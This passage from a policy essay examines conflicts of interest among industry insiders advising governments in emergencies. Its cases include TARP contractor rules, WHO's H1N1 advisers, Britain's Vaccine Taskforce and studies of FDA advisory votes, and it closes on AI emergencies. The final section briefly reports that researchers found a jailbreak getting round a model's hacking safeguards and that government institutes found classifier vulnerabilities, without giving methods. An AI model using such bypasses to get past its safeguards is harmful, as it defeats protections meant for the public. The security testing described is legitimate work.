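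The New York Fed asked for a waiver that would let Friedman stay. It was about to lose its president, Timothy Geithner, to the Treasury, and wanted Friedman to lead the search for a successor. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington did not grant the waiver until January 21, 2009. In December, while the request was pending, Friedman bought another 37,300 Goldman shares. He bought 15,300 more the day after the Board granted it. By the time The Wall Street Journal reported the purchases in May, the shares had gained roughly $3 million. Friedman said he had done nothing improper, and resigned within days.

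GAO reviewed the Federal Reserve banks' directors in 2011 and found that they had not helped decide who received emergency loans. That makes it less likely that Friedman helped Goldman, but it does not remove the objection to his purchases. A waiver is supposed to deal with a known interest, and his interest grew while officials were considering the waiver. The simplest precaution would have been to forbid new purchases until they decided. Slaoui's contract at least barred him from buying more pharmaceutical securities.

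The Federal Reserve tightened its policy on such waivers in late 2009. In 2010, Congress stopped the directors who represent commercial banks from voting on the appointment of regional Federal Reserve bank presidents.

### The rules for the rescue's contractors

The Treasury also needed help from outside firms. On October 3, 2008, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a fund of up to $700 billion for buying distressed assets and supporting banks. Most of the people who knew how to value such assets worked for firms that owned them, traded them or advised those who did. Section 108 of the law therefore authorized the Treasury to manage or prohibit conflicts of interest in the program.

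Treasury published its rules 110 days later. In the U.S. Treasury's *TARP Conflicts of Interest* (2009), it reasoned that the potential for conflict was greatest in buying, valuing, managing and selling assets. It exempted administrative services, such as parking, whose providers had little say over decisions. The final version, which is the U.S. Treasury's *TARP Conflicts of Interest* (2011), makes up Part 31 of title 31 of the federal regulations. It works as follows:

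1. Before Treasury signs a contract, the firm discloses its own conflicts and proposes a written plan to deal with them. The plan might wall off information, sell assets, end a business relationship or keep the firm out of certain work. Treasury must find that the plan is adequate or expressly waive the conflict. Once Treasury approves the plan, it becomes an enforceable part of the contract.
2. Before starting work, each "key individual" tells the firm in writing about relevant personal, business and financial ties, including those of a spouse and dependent children. If the work concerns troubled assets, the information must be at least as extensive as the confidential report that many federal employees file.
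3. The firm must take anyone with a personal conflict off the work, unless measures have neutralized the conflict to the satisfaction of the program's chief compliance officer, a Treasury official, or that officer grants a waiver.
4. Within ten business days of the contract's start, the firm certifies that its key individuals have no conflicts, or only ones that an approved plan or waiver covers. It renews the certification at least once a year.
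5. If a new conflict appears, the firm has five business days to report it and say what it will do.

A firm that advises on a program for buying assets may not sell its own assets to Treasury through that program, and a firm that helps manage or sell particular assets may not buy them, unless Treasury agrees to safeguards or waives the ban. If a firm breaks the rules, Treasury can refuse to pay for the affected work, end the contract or bar the firm from future contracts, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Enforcement* (2013). Lying to Treasury in a certification is a crime.

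The most important provision in Part 31 is its definition of a key individual, which covers anyone who participates "personally and substantially" in the contract, including by making a recommendation or giving advice. Treasury borrowed the wording from the ethics rules for federal employees and added that someone can qualify by advising colleagues inside the firm, even without speaking to the government. The conflict rules in the general purchasing rulebook cover only contractors' staff who help an agency buy things.

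Under a similar HHS rule in 2020, Slaoui would clearly have been a key individual. ADV would have had to take him off the work or persuade an HHS compliance officer that his conflict was under control. It might have offered the donation clause, leaving the officer to decide whether that neutralized the conflict. ADV's certification would have been due in early June, about eight weeks before GSK's award.

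Part 31 would not necessarily have made Slaoui sell. The compliance officer may grant a waiver whenever it is clearly "in the government's interest". Need alone can probably justify this waiver, unlike a section 208 waiver for an ordinary employee. The rule also does not require Treasury to publish waivers or disclosures. Its main advantage over Slaoui's contract is that a government official, rather than the contractor, makes the final decision on whether a conflict is acceptable.

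Firms objected to much of the rule, and Treasury conceded some points. The 2009 version was modeled on the longer public disclosure form, which companies called invasive. GAO suggested the shorter confidential form, and Treasury adopted it. Treasury also dropped a requirement to monitor "close personal relationships", which firms considered too vague, and limited the duty to spouses and dependent children. As a result, the final rule covers ties to friends and former colleagues less thoroughly than financial interests.

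Treasury refused, however, to exempt law firms that followed their profession's own conflict rules. It also rejected a threshold below which a firm could ignore a conflict, because such a threshold "could invite abuse".

Several firms said that ten business days was too short to collect and certify everyone's interests. Treasury replied that in its experience ten days was enough, partly because a firm could begin before signing, and that a firm with many key individuals could ask for more time. Treasury was defending its own rule, but it had used it for more than two years by then, so its experience is decent evidence that contractors can go through a conflict review during an emergency. HHS had 74 days between the start of Slaoui's contract and the award to GSK.

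Part 31 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026, but it applies only to TARP because Congress wrote section 108 for that program alone. HHS had no equivalent rule when the next emergency came, so it drafted its own terms.

### WHO's advisers in the 2009 flu pandemic

In June 2009 WHO declared a new H1N1 influenza a pandemic. The declaration triggered contracts that committed some governments to buy vaccine. Many governments had also stockpiled the antiviral drugs Tamiflu, made by Roche, and Relenza, made by GSK. The pandemic was milder than experts had feared, and governments were left with large amounts of vaccine they did not need.

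A year later, the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published an investigation by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*. It examined WHO's 2004 guidance on using vaccines and antivirals in a pandemic, which advised countries to consider stockpiling. Three of the scientists who helped prepare the guidance, Fred Hayden, Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson, had been paid by Roche, GSK or both for work such as consulting and lecturing. The guidance did not mention these ties, though the scientists had declared them in other publications.

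WHO already required its experts to declare their interests. But it kept the declarations confidential, so a health minister reading the guidance could not take them into account. The declarations protected the public only if WHO staff acted on them.

WHO was even more secretive about the emergency committee that advised its director-general, Margaret Chan, on declaring the pandemic. It named the chair but not the other members until August 2010, when the pandemic was over. WHO said that anonymity protected them from outside pressure, including from companies. That is a reasonable argument, because a drug company can't easily lobby someone it can't identify. But anonymity also kept outsiders from noticing that several members, including Monto, had ties to industry.

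An independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed WHO's response and reported in May 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance and no sign that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. But it criticized WHO for keeping the emergency committee's membership secret and for weak conflict-of-interest procedures, and it recommended clearer standards and more disclosure.

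The review offers more reassurance about corruption than about bias. In 2004, experts with and without industry ties commonly advised stockpiling antivirals, perhaps partly because companies paid for so much of the research. WHO could have avoided much of the suspicion by disclosing the ties in its guidance. Because it did not, critics could blame them for every decision that later looked excessive.

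WHO has since changed its practice. When it convened an emergency committee on COVID-19 in January 2020, it published the members' names.

### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

The same week that Slaoui started in Washington, Britain recruited Kate Bingham to chair its Vaccine Taskforce, which chose and bought COVID-19 vaccines. She was a managing partner of SV Health Investors, a venture capital firm that backs biotechnology companies. She reported to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, took no pay and returned to her firm after about seven months.

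Kate Bingham's position as chair of the UK Vaccine Taskforce resembled Slaoui's. The government chose her without an open competition, and her career and future income depended on the industry she was buying from. Her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister. But she does not appear to have had a large personal stake in a company that was selling vaccines to the program, as Slaoui did in GSK.

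Britain has no equivalent of section 208. Its 2015 purchasing regulations required public bodies to identify and deal with conflicts of interest, and codes of conduct covered officials and advisers, but a breach was not normally a crime. Britain relied more on dividing the decisions. Bingham's team assessed the vaccines and negotiated the purchases, which a panel of ministers then approved, much as HHS said its board did.

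The worst controversy about Bingham came in November 2020, when The Sunday Times reported that she had shown a private online conference of American investors a list of vaccines the government was considering. Her department replied that she had focused on public information and told the experts attending little they could not have worked out themselves. Even so, an investor who runs a public program has information that other investors would pay for, and a rule about shareholdings does not address that.

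Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had a more conventional conflict. He had been GSK's head of research until 2018. In September 2020 The Daily Telegraph reported that he still held about £600,000 of GSK shares, a deferred bonus that he would receive the following April. He had proposed the taskforce and chaired its expert advisory panel. The government said it had taken appropriate steps when it hired him and that he had no part in commercial decisions, which ministers made. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, said he had not known about the shares.

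Vallance's holding was less than a tenth of Slaoui's, and he had not chosen to invest in GSK while in office. The government could still have avoided the problem by asking GSK to pay the bonus early or in cash, by keeping him off the vaccine panel, or, most easily, by publishing the holding in the spring.

On July 29, 2020, Britain announced an order for up to 60 million doses of the vaccine from Sanofi and GSK, two days before the United States announced its own. A second government's choice of the same vaccine gives Slaoui some support, but that government was also taking advice from a man with GSK shares. Orders from Canada and the European Union in September are better evidence that a buyer without such a tie could find the vaccine attractive.

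The taskforce succeeded by most measures. By December 2020 it had secured up to 357 million doses of seven vaccines, and on December 8 Britain became the first Western country to begin mass vaccination. One participant's closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) suggested that Bingham, her deputy Clive Dix and others had shown "the gold standard of independence and impact". The same submission called the program for treatments slower, more bureaucratic and more limited in its results. The comparison suggests that independence and money helped the vaccine program, but it can't separate the effect of Bingham's industry experience from that of her freedom and funding.

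Heather Hallett, the judge who chairs the inquiry, published its findings on vaccines and treatments in April 2026. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, she called the development and distribution of vaccines one of the success stories of the pandemic. In a statement to Parliament the same day, Prime Minister Starmer (2026) credited Britain's life sciences industry, its public health system and its staff. These judgments about the program's performance support recruiting someone like Bingham, but they do not show that Vallance needed to keep his shares.

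Auditors were more critical of how Britain handled conflicts in its other pandemic purchases. In November 2020 the National Audit Office found that departments had not always documented how they dealt with potential conflicts of interest when they awarded contracts without competition. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, a public body must assess conflicts in writing before it starts a purchase and keep the assessment under review. The duty covers anyone who influences the decision, so it should include outside advisers as well as officials.

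### The cases compared

No one proved that an insider in any of these programs changed a decision to make money. The cases differ in who had to approve the conflict and whether the public could learn of it at the time.

| Insiders | Stake | Main rule | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar-a-year men, both world wars | Company salaries, shares and careers | Ban on dealing with their own firms | They supplied expertise; critics blamed them for slow conversion of factories | Exemptions for unpaid executives in 1950, limits in 1955, repeal of the exemptions in 2009 |
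| Henry Paulson, 2006 to 2009 | Nearly $500 million of Goldman shares, which he sold; ties to former colleagues | Sale, recusal, then a waiver | Recusal failed in the crisis; the public learned of the waiver almost a year later | No rule specific to his case |
| Stephen Friedman, 2008 to 2009 | Goldman board seat and shares | Ban on both for his post, then a waiver | He bought more shares while the waiver was pending, and resigned | Stricter Federal Reserve policy on waivers |
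| TARP contractors, from 2008 | Assets, clients and staff investments | Part 31: disclosure, an approved plan and certification | Treasury found the ten-day deadline workable | Shorter disclosure form in 2011; no extension to other programs |
| WHO advisers, 2004 to 2010 | Payments from Roche, GSK and other companies | Confidential declarations | A journal revealed the ties; a review found no malfeasance | WHO began naming emergency committee members |
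| Kate Bingham, 2020 | Partnership in a venture capital firm | Codes of conduct; ministers approved purchases | Fast, successful buying; a dispute about sharing information with investors | Written conflict assessments for public purchases from 2025 |
| Patrick Vallance, 2020 | About £600,000 of GSK shares | Codes of conduct; no role in commercial decisions | A newspaper revealed the holding after the GSK order | The same assessments, which extend to advisers |

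## Do financial ties change what officials and advisers decide?

Researchers have compared many similar decisions by people with and without a financial stake, including drug reviewers, cabinet nominees, patent examiners and laboratory volunteers. The effects they find are usually modest and depend heavily on the kind of tie. This evidence is only indirect for Operation Warp Speed, because nobody can observe how the program would have gone under a leader who owned no GSK shares.

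### Votes on new drugs

A vote on a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee is the nearest equivalent to choosing a vaccine. The members are outside experts, many of them academic physicians, who advise the agency on whether to approve a drug. As special government employees, they must report ties to the company that makes the drug, known as the sponsor, and to its competitors. The FDA makes the final decision, but it usually followed its advisers between 2010 and 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

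*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) is based on the transcripts of 221 meetings held from 2001 through 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict of interest. To see whether the ties affected votes, Lurie and colleagues compared people with and without ties at the same meeting, using 76 meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a specific drug. Comparing people within a meeting holds the drug constant, so broad support for a good drug can't be mistaken for bias.

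Members with a tie to a competitor were 1.2 times as likely as members without one to vote for the drug. Members with a tie to the sponsor were 0.74 times as likely, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings, and the true value could have been between 0.39 and 1.39.

The result for competitors is odd, because a member who owns shares in a rival company should vote against the drug if she votes for financial gain. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company might reflect a generally favorable attitude to the industry. The FDA concluded that members tended to vote against their financial interests. Both could be right, and in either case the members' beliefs would have influenced their votes more than their financial interests did.

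Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without anyone who had a financial tie. The margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 of 43 meetings, but the result did not change at any of them. The shift in margins is weaker evidence of influence than it appears, because many of the votes were unanimous, and removing any supporter from a unanimous vote shrinks the margin.

An average over many meetings can hide a rare one in which ties mattered a great deal. In 2005 a committee considered whether three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller, were too risky to stay on the market. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 percent among the other members. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. Lurie and colleagues' data do not include this meeting because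 it took place after the period they studied.

The FDA then paid a consulting firm to repeat the analysis with more meetings. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) covered 172 votes through early 2008 and added medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. The researchers found no evidence that members tended to vote for their own interests. When they set aside unanimous votes and removed members with ties to the sponsor, the margin became less favorable to the product at 19 meetings and more favorable at 18, about what chance would produce.

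Excluding everyone with financial ties would have changed the outcome of 7 of 139 votes. Six of those changes would have created or broken an even split, and the seventh would have reversed the result. In that vote, in May 2007, a committee decided 9 to 6 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, would exceed its risks for young children with no history of wheezing. Without the members who had financial ties, the vote would have gone the other way.

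### Ties to one company and ties to several

Lurie, Ackerley and their colleagues counted members who had ties to both the sponsor and a competitor in both groups. This may have hidden an effect, because such members' interests partly cancel out. If approval of a drug would add $1,000 to the value of a member's shares in the sponsor and take $1,000 off her shares in its rival, she would count as having two conflicts but have nothing to gain from voting either way. A colleague who owned only the sponsor's shares would gain $1,000 from approval.

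Pham-Kanter (2014) separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those with ties to its competitors as well, in a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 people between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties to the sponsor alone had odds of voting for it about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with none. According to The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014), members overall had a 52 percent chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63 percent for those with ties to it alone and 84 percent for those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor but not for any competitor.

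FDA advisory committee members who owned a stake in only the sponsor tended to vote more favorably toward it, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). Members who had received speaking fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely than members without ties to vote for the sponsor.

These differences don't prove that the ties changed anyone's vote. A company tends to invite scientists who already think well of its drug onto its advisory board, and they would probably have voted for it anyway. This problem particularly affects the 84 percent figure. It affects share ownership less because people buy shares for many reasons, though an expert who believes in a drug may also invest in its maker.

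Later findings are mixed. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Because the direction of the link depends on the definition, the study doesn't support a strong claim either way.

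*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies and also found mixed evidence on whether financial ties are linked to how members vote. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favorable testimony. FDA does not screen these speakers for conflicts. Companies recruit some of them and pay for their travel, so much of the difference probably comes from companies choosing people who already agree with them.

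Undeclared ties make all these comparisons less reliable. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that at 38 percent of committee meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one patient or consumer representative belonged to an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At 11 percent, the group's funders included the sponsor. They did not test whether these ties affected votes. But if earlier researchers counted some of these representatives as free of conflicts, they would have tended to underestimate any difference between members with and without conflicts.

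### The price of excluding people

In 2007 Congress limited the number of waivers that FDA could give to advisory committee members with conflicts of interest. Cooper and Golec found that the members' average expertise then dropped sharply and that votes for approval went up, the opposite of what critics of industry ties would have expected. Other things may have changed at FDA in those years, so the law may not explain the whole increase. The loss of expertise is easier to attribute to the law, because companies looking for consultants often want the same specialists that FDA wants as advisers.

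The economist Danielle Li found a similar trade-off in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), a study of the scientists who review grant applications for NIH. Reviewers favored applications in their own area of research, but they were also better at telling which of those would lead to good work. Li estimated that the gain in information slightly outweighed the bias. The reviewers' interest was intellectual, not financial, so this result supports recruiting insiders more than letting them keep their shares.

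Congress removed the limit on waivers in 2012, but FDA still grants few of them. From 2015 through 2024, members with waivers made up at most about 4 percent of participants in any year, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). For 17 meetings on painkillers and anesthetics, FDA sent 496 invitations, and its ethics review led to 15 recusals and one waiver, for a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms.

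Federal vaccine advisers also have fewer conflicts of interest than Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of HHS, has claimed. Researchers who checked meetings from 2000 through 2024 found that an average of 13.5 percent of the members of the committee that recommends vaccines to the public had conflicts each year, according to CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*. Kennedy put the figure at 97 percent.

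### What investors expect from a friend in office

Votes are easy to count, but most officials don't vote. Economists who want to know whether a company benefits from a tie to a senior official often look at its share price when the news of the appointment breaks. This method is called an event study. The researcher first estimates how the shares would have moved without the news, usually from how they normally move with the market, and then subtracts:

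abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a bank's shares normally move in step with other financial shares, but rise 11 percent on the day of the news while the others rise 5 percent, the bank's abnormal return is 6 percent. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *The value of connections in turbulent times*, applied this method to the nomination of Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York Fed. On the afternoon of Friday, November 21, 2008, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Geithner as Treasury Secretary. From a sample of 603 financial firms, they identified those whose executives had met with Geithner or served with him on nonprofit boards. Shares in these connected firms gained about 6 percent relative to other financial firms by the end of the first full trading day,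 and about 12 percent after ten trading days. When Geithner's unpaid taxes threatened the nomination in January, the connected firms lost value, though the drop was smaller and harder to measure.

The government rescued Citigroup, a connected firm, that same weekend, which could have distorted the results. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked at Friday alone, and also dropped Citigroup and every firm whose shares moved closely with it. The effect remained, and it also remained when they compared firms of similar size and exposure to the crisis, so it was probably not just relief that someone competent would be in charge.

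Geithner had never worked in the private sector. Acemoglu and colleagues considered bribery implausible and thought the hope of a future job was an unlikely motive. They favored a simpler explanation, which they called "connections in a crisis". The Treasury Secretary had just received broad power to decide which banks got public money. In their account, an official who has to act within days calls people he knows, listens to them and hires some of them. In a VoxEU column, they cited evidence that lobbyists lose a great deal of income when a senator they know leaves Congress.

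The same method shows little effect in calmer times. Connected firms did not gain when presidents nominated Paul O'Neill, John Snow or Jack Lew to the same post, and Goldman Sachs shares fell when George W. Bush nominated Henry Paulson. Other economists estimated the value of a tie to Vice President Dick Cheney at almost exactly zero. This pattern fits the crisis explanation, but it includes only one nomination in the middle of a crisis, and Acemoglu and colleagues devised the explanation to account for it. They cite some supporting research, which found that American legislators grew unusually rich during the Civil War but not before or after it.

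Investors may value a company's ties to officials even without a crisis. In *The value of the revolving door*, Luechinger and Moser (2014) studied the announcements of all Senate-confirmed appointees to the Defense Department under six administrations, and found that companies' shares rose abnormally when someone from the company got a post. Those companies' close competitors did not gain, so investors were not simply expecting more military spending. An earlier version of the paper reported larger effects for top jobs and for news that investors had not anticipated.

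The two findings are easier to reconcile if the value of connections depends on an official's discretion over particular companies. Most Treasury Secretaries rarely decide the fate of a single bank, but Defense Department officials choose among contractors every day. Operation Warp Speed combined a crisis with large purchases from a few companies, so by this reasoning connections should have been especially valuable.

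The Defense Department appointees generally had to sell their shares in military contractors before taking office. Investors still expected the appointees' old companies to benefit, perhaps because the new officials would favor familiar products or understand them better.

A larger weakness is that share prices reflect what investors expected rather than what an official did, and investors may have been wrong about Geithner. The size of the jump also depends on how surprised they were. If a nomination would add 12 percent to a company's value but investors already gave it an even chance, the shares rise only about 6 percent on the news.

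A few researchers have compared firms' connections with the government's decisions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Duchin and Sosyura (2012), who found that financial firms with ties to Congress were more likely to receive money from the 2008 rescue fund and later performed worse than unconnected firms. If the government had used connections only to find the soundest firms, the connected ones should have done at least as well.

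### Future employers

An official may also favor a company because she hopes to work there. Patent examiners are well suited to studying this because they make many similar decisions, and researchers can see who later hired them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners at the US patent office granted significantly more patents to the firms that later employed them. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring.

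Patent examiners were also lenient toward firms near the one that later hired them, even though those neighbors never hired them, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann's research brief for the Cato Institute. The researchers looked at neighboring firms on the theory that people choose a city as well as an employer. Admiration for a firm's technology could explain why an examiner approves its patents and later wants to work there, but it less easily explains leniency toward the firm's neighbors. The patents in question also had broader claims, and later inventors cited them less often, a sign of lower quality. This is better evidence than a share price because it concerns what officials did.

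The hope of a private job can also make officials stricter. In one five-year period, former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces US securities law, filed 789 notices that they intended to represent clients before the agency, according to the University of Chicago's Booth business school. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 of the commission's lawyers in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015). Those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued companies more aggressively than those who did not, though lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

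David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (2014) that more bank regulators left for industry when enforcement was strict. This would be hard to explain if banks were mainly rewarding regulators for going easy on them. A bank under pressure wants to hire someone who knows the rules, and regulators who have enforced them know them best.

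The effect of a possible future job probably depends on what the employer is paying for. A law firm that defends companies wants a lawyer who has won hard cases, so an ambitious government lawyer has a reason to win them. A company that applies for patents, by contrast, benefits directly from a lenient examiner. An official who buys from a company is closer to the examiner's position.

### Does disclosure help?

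Many conflict-of-interest rules rely on disclosure, on the theory that people who know about an adviser's stake can allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from another volunteer who had examined the jar up close. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high.

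| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Estimators discounted it by about $6 instead of $3, but advisers had raised it by $4, so the estimators ended up further from the truth than they would have been without disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel free to push their own interests once they have given fair warning.

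In experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people sometimes follow advice they distrust because refusing it would seem like an accusation. This pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Most of those who would have to disclose it avoided it, and their advice improved.

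Disclosing financial ties may have little effect outside the laboratory. In 2021, Susannah Rose and colleagues published a field experiment with about 1,900 patients at a medical center, which told some of them about industry payments to their doctors. Those patients learned something about the payments, but they trusted their doctors as much as before and kept their appointments.

These results don't justify keeping an official's holdings secret, because an ethics office that receives a list of shares can order a sale or a recusal, while the estimators could only guess how much to discount the advice. The results are more troubling for HHS's arrangement, in which senior officials knew about Slaoui's GSK shares and took his advice anyway. The board that approved his proposals was in roughly the estimators' position, because its members could not inspect the science as closely as he could.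 They may have discounted his advice because of his stake, but the experiments suggest that people in that position discount too little.

### One leader with one large holding

Pham-Kanter's results are the most relevant to Slaoui because his largest known stake was in one competitor. While he also held Moderna options, he had a financial interest in two competitors. Selling the options removed the larger temptation, but it also made him more like the members with ties to a single company, the group that tended to vote in that company's favor. Selling both holdings would have avoided this.

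A leader's bias also affects the outcome more than a committee member's. Suppose ten members of an 11-member committee each have a 52 percent chance of voting for a drug, independently of one another. The eleventh owns shares in the sponsor and has a 63 percent chance. Her vote matters only if the others split five to five, which happens about 24 percent of the time, so her extra 11 percentage points raise the drug's chance of winning by less than 3 points. If she decided alone, they would raise it by all 11. On real committees, a member's bias matters even less, because nearly half of the votes are unanimous.

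Slaoui was somewhere in between, since a board approved his recommendations but he was not one of 11 equals.

It is much harder to estimate how much a stake of nearly $10 million would bias someone's decisions. Under FDA's rules in the early 2000s, an investment of more than $100,000 in an affected company automatically excluded a member. Of the roughly 250 investments Ackerley and colleagues recorded, only two were above that amount, and neither was in a sponsor. Slaoui's holding was about a hundred times the limit. The rules kept such people out, so the studies include nobody with a holding like his.

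The committee members also had little to gain from their votes. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) found that the meetings had weak or undetectable effects on the share prices of the companies concerned. If a meeting moves a share price by 1 percent, a member with $20,000 of stock gains or loses $200. The same movement in GSK's shares would have been worth about $100,000 to Slaoui. The larger sum might have biased him more, but it would also have been harder for him to overlook, and he might have leaned against GSK to protect his reputation. Nobody has good data on which response is more common among officials.

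His confidence in his own integrity doesn't settle whether financial ties influence his decisions. In one survey that The Incidental Economist describes, only 5 percent of radiation oncologists thought gifts from industry might affect them, but a third thought gifts would affect their colleagues. In another study, 85 percent of the doctors interviewed said free trips to drug company symposia would not influence their prescribing, but prescriptions of the promoted drugs nearly tripled after the trips.

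Emergencies can make financial ties matter more or less than they do in routine votes. Leaders have more discretion, less time and fewer people checking their work, and Geithner's case suggests that investors expect personal connections to matter more under those conditions. But the public judges a leader like Slaoui by whether the program succeeds, and patent examiners and committee members rarely face that kind of judgment. The damage to his reputation from failure would have far outweighed anything he could have gained by favoring GSK. This gave him a strong reason to choose at least one vaccine that worked, but a much weaker reason to choose the best vaccine for every place in the portfolio.

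The research on connections also suggests that selling shares solves only part of the problem. Geithner had no stake in the banks he knew, and the Defense Department's appointees had generally sold their shares, yet investors still expected the companies to benefit. Slaoui had no known shares in Pfizer, so his reliance on assurances from its chief executive fits an explanation based on connections better than one based on money.

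## What would a conflict of interest look like in an AI emergency?

In an AI emergency, a government would probably depend on industry insiders even more than Operation Warp Speed did. Vaccine makers had to give regulators their trial data, so people outside the companies could check whether the vaccines worked. Frontier developers mostly choose what to tell the US government about their models, and they employ many of the people who could interpret that information.

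### Where the expertise is

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and universities produced one on their own. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive, but a few omissions would hardly change these proportions. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95.

Computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. It separately estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But frontier developers probably don't use most of that power, according to Epoch AI, so a government could in principle rent some to run its own tests.

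Senior researchers are harder to count. But people learn to train and safeguard the largest models mainly by doing it, and few organizations outside industry can afford that work. Governments also struggle to match industry pay. The main US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, while frontier developers advertise research jobs with salaries well above that, plus shares.

CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the US Commerce Department center that tests advanced AI models, had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, according to the think tank IFP, which estimated that even a limited version would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed giving it $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet tell what the center would need, FedScoop reported. Companies work with CAISSI voluntarily, and it hires only US citizens, according to its parent agency, NIST. That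 rules out many of the foreign researchers who work for American developers. Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, with roughly £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff by its own account.

Even so, small government teams have found weaknesses. According to Anthropic, CAISI and the British institute tested its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, and found a range of vulnerabilities both before and after release. The National Security Agency (NSA) has long experience of hacking and defending computer systems. Academics, private testing firms and former employees of the developers also know a great deal. A government that wants general AI expertise can therefore find people without a current stake in a developer.

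A government can't find outsiders who know everything about a particular model. Only the developer has full access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and to the logs of what people have asked it to do. If someone discovers a way around the model's safeguards, a university researcher can judge how dangerous the method looks, but only the developer can search the logs to see whether anyone has already used it in an attack. The developer's engineers also know which fixes they have already tried. A government would need to question these people in an emergency, but it would not necessarily need to let them advise on what to do about their employer.

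### What a government might have to decide

| Decision | What officials need to know | How an adviser's stake in the developer could distort the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Order a model's withdrawal | What harm it makes possible that other models don't | She plays down the danger |
| Restrict access to a model | Which users need it and which are dangerous | She favors limits that spare the biggest customers |
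| Seize or inspect systems | Where the weights and logs are, and how to secure them | She exaggerates the damage an inspection would do |
| Choose a supplier for defense | Which model is most capable and reliable | She prefers the product she knows |
| Judge whether a company has fixed a fault | Whether the repair survives attacks the company did not try | She accepts the company's own tests |

A stake in a rival would usually push the other way, toward exaggerating the danger and doubting the repair.

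Only the choice of a defense supplier closely resembles what Slaoui did. Judging a repair resembles his dealings with Pfizer over its delays.

### The order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model for general use. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic added safeguards to Fable to block that kind of work. Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to get around those safeguards.

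*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then called a meeting of top White House officials, The Decoder reported.

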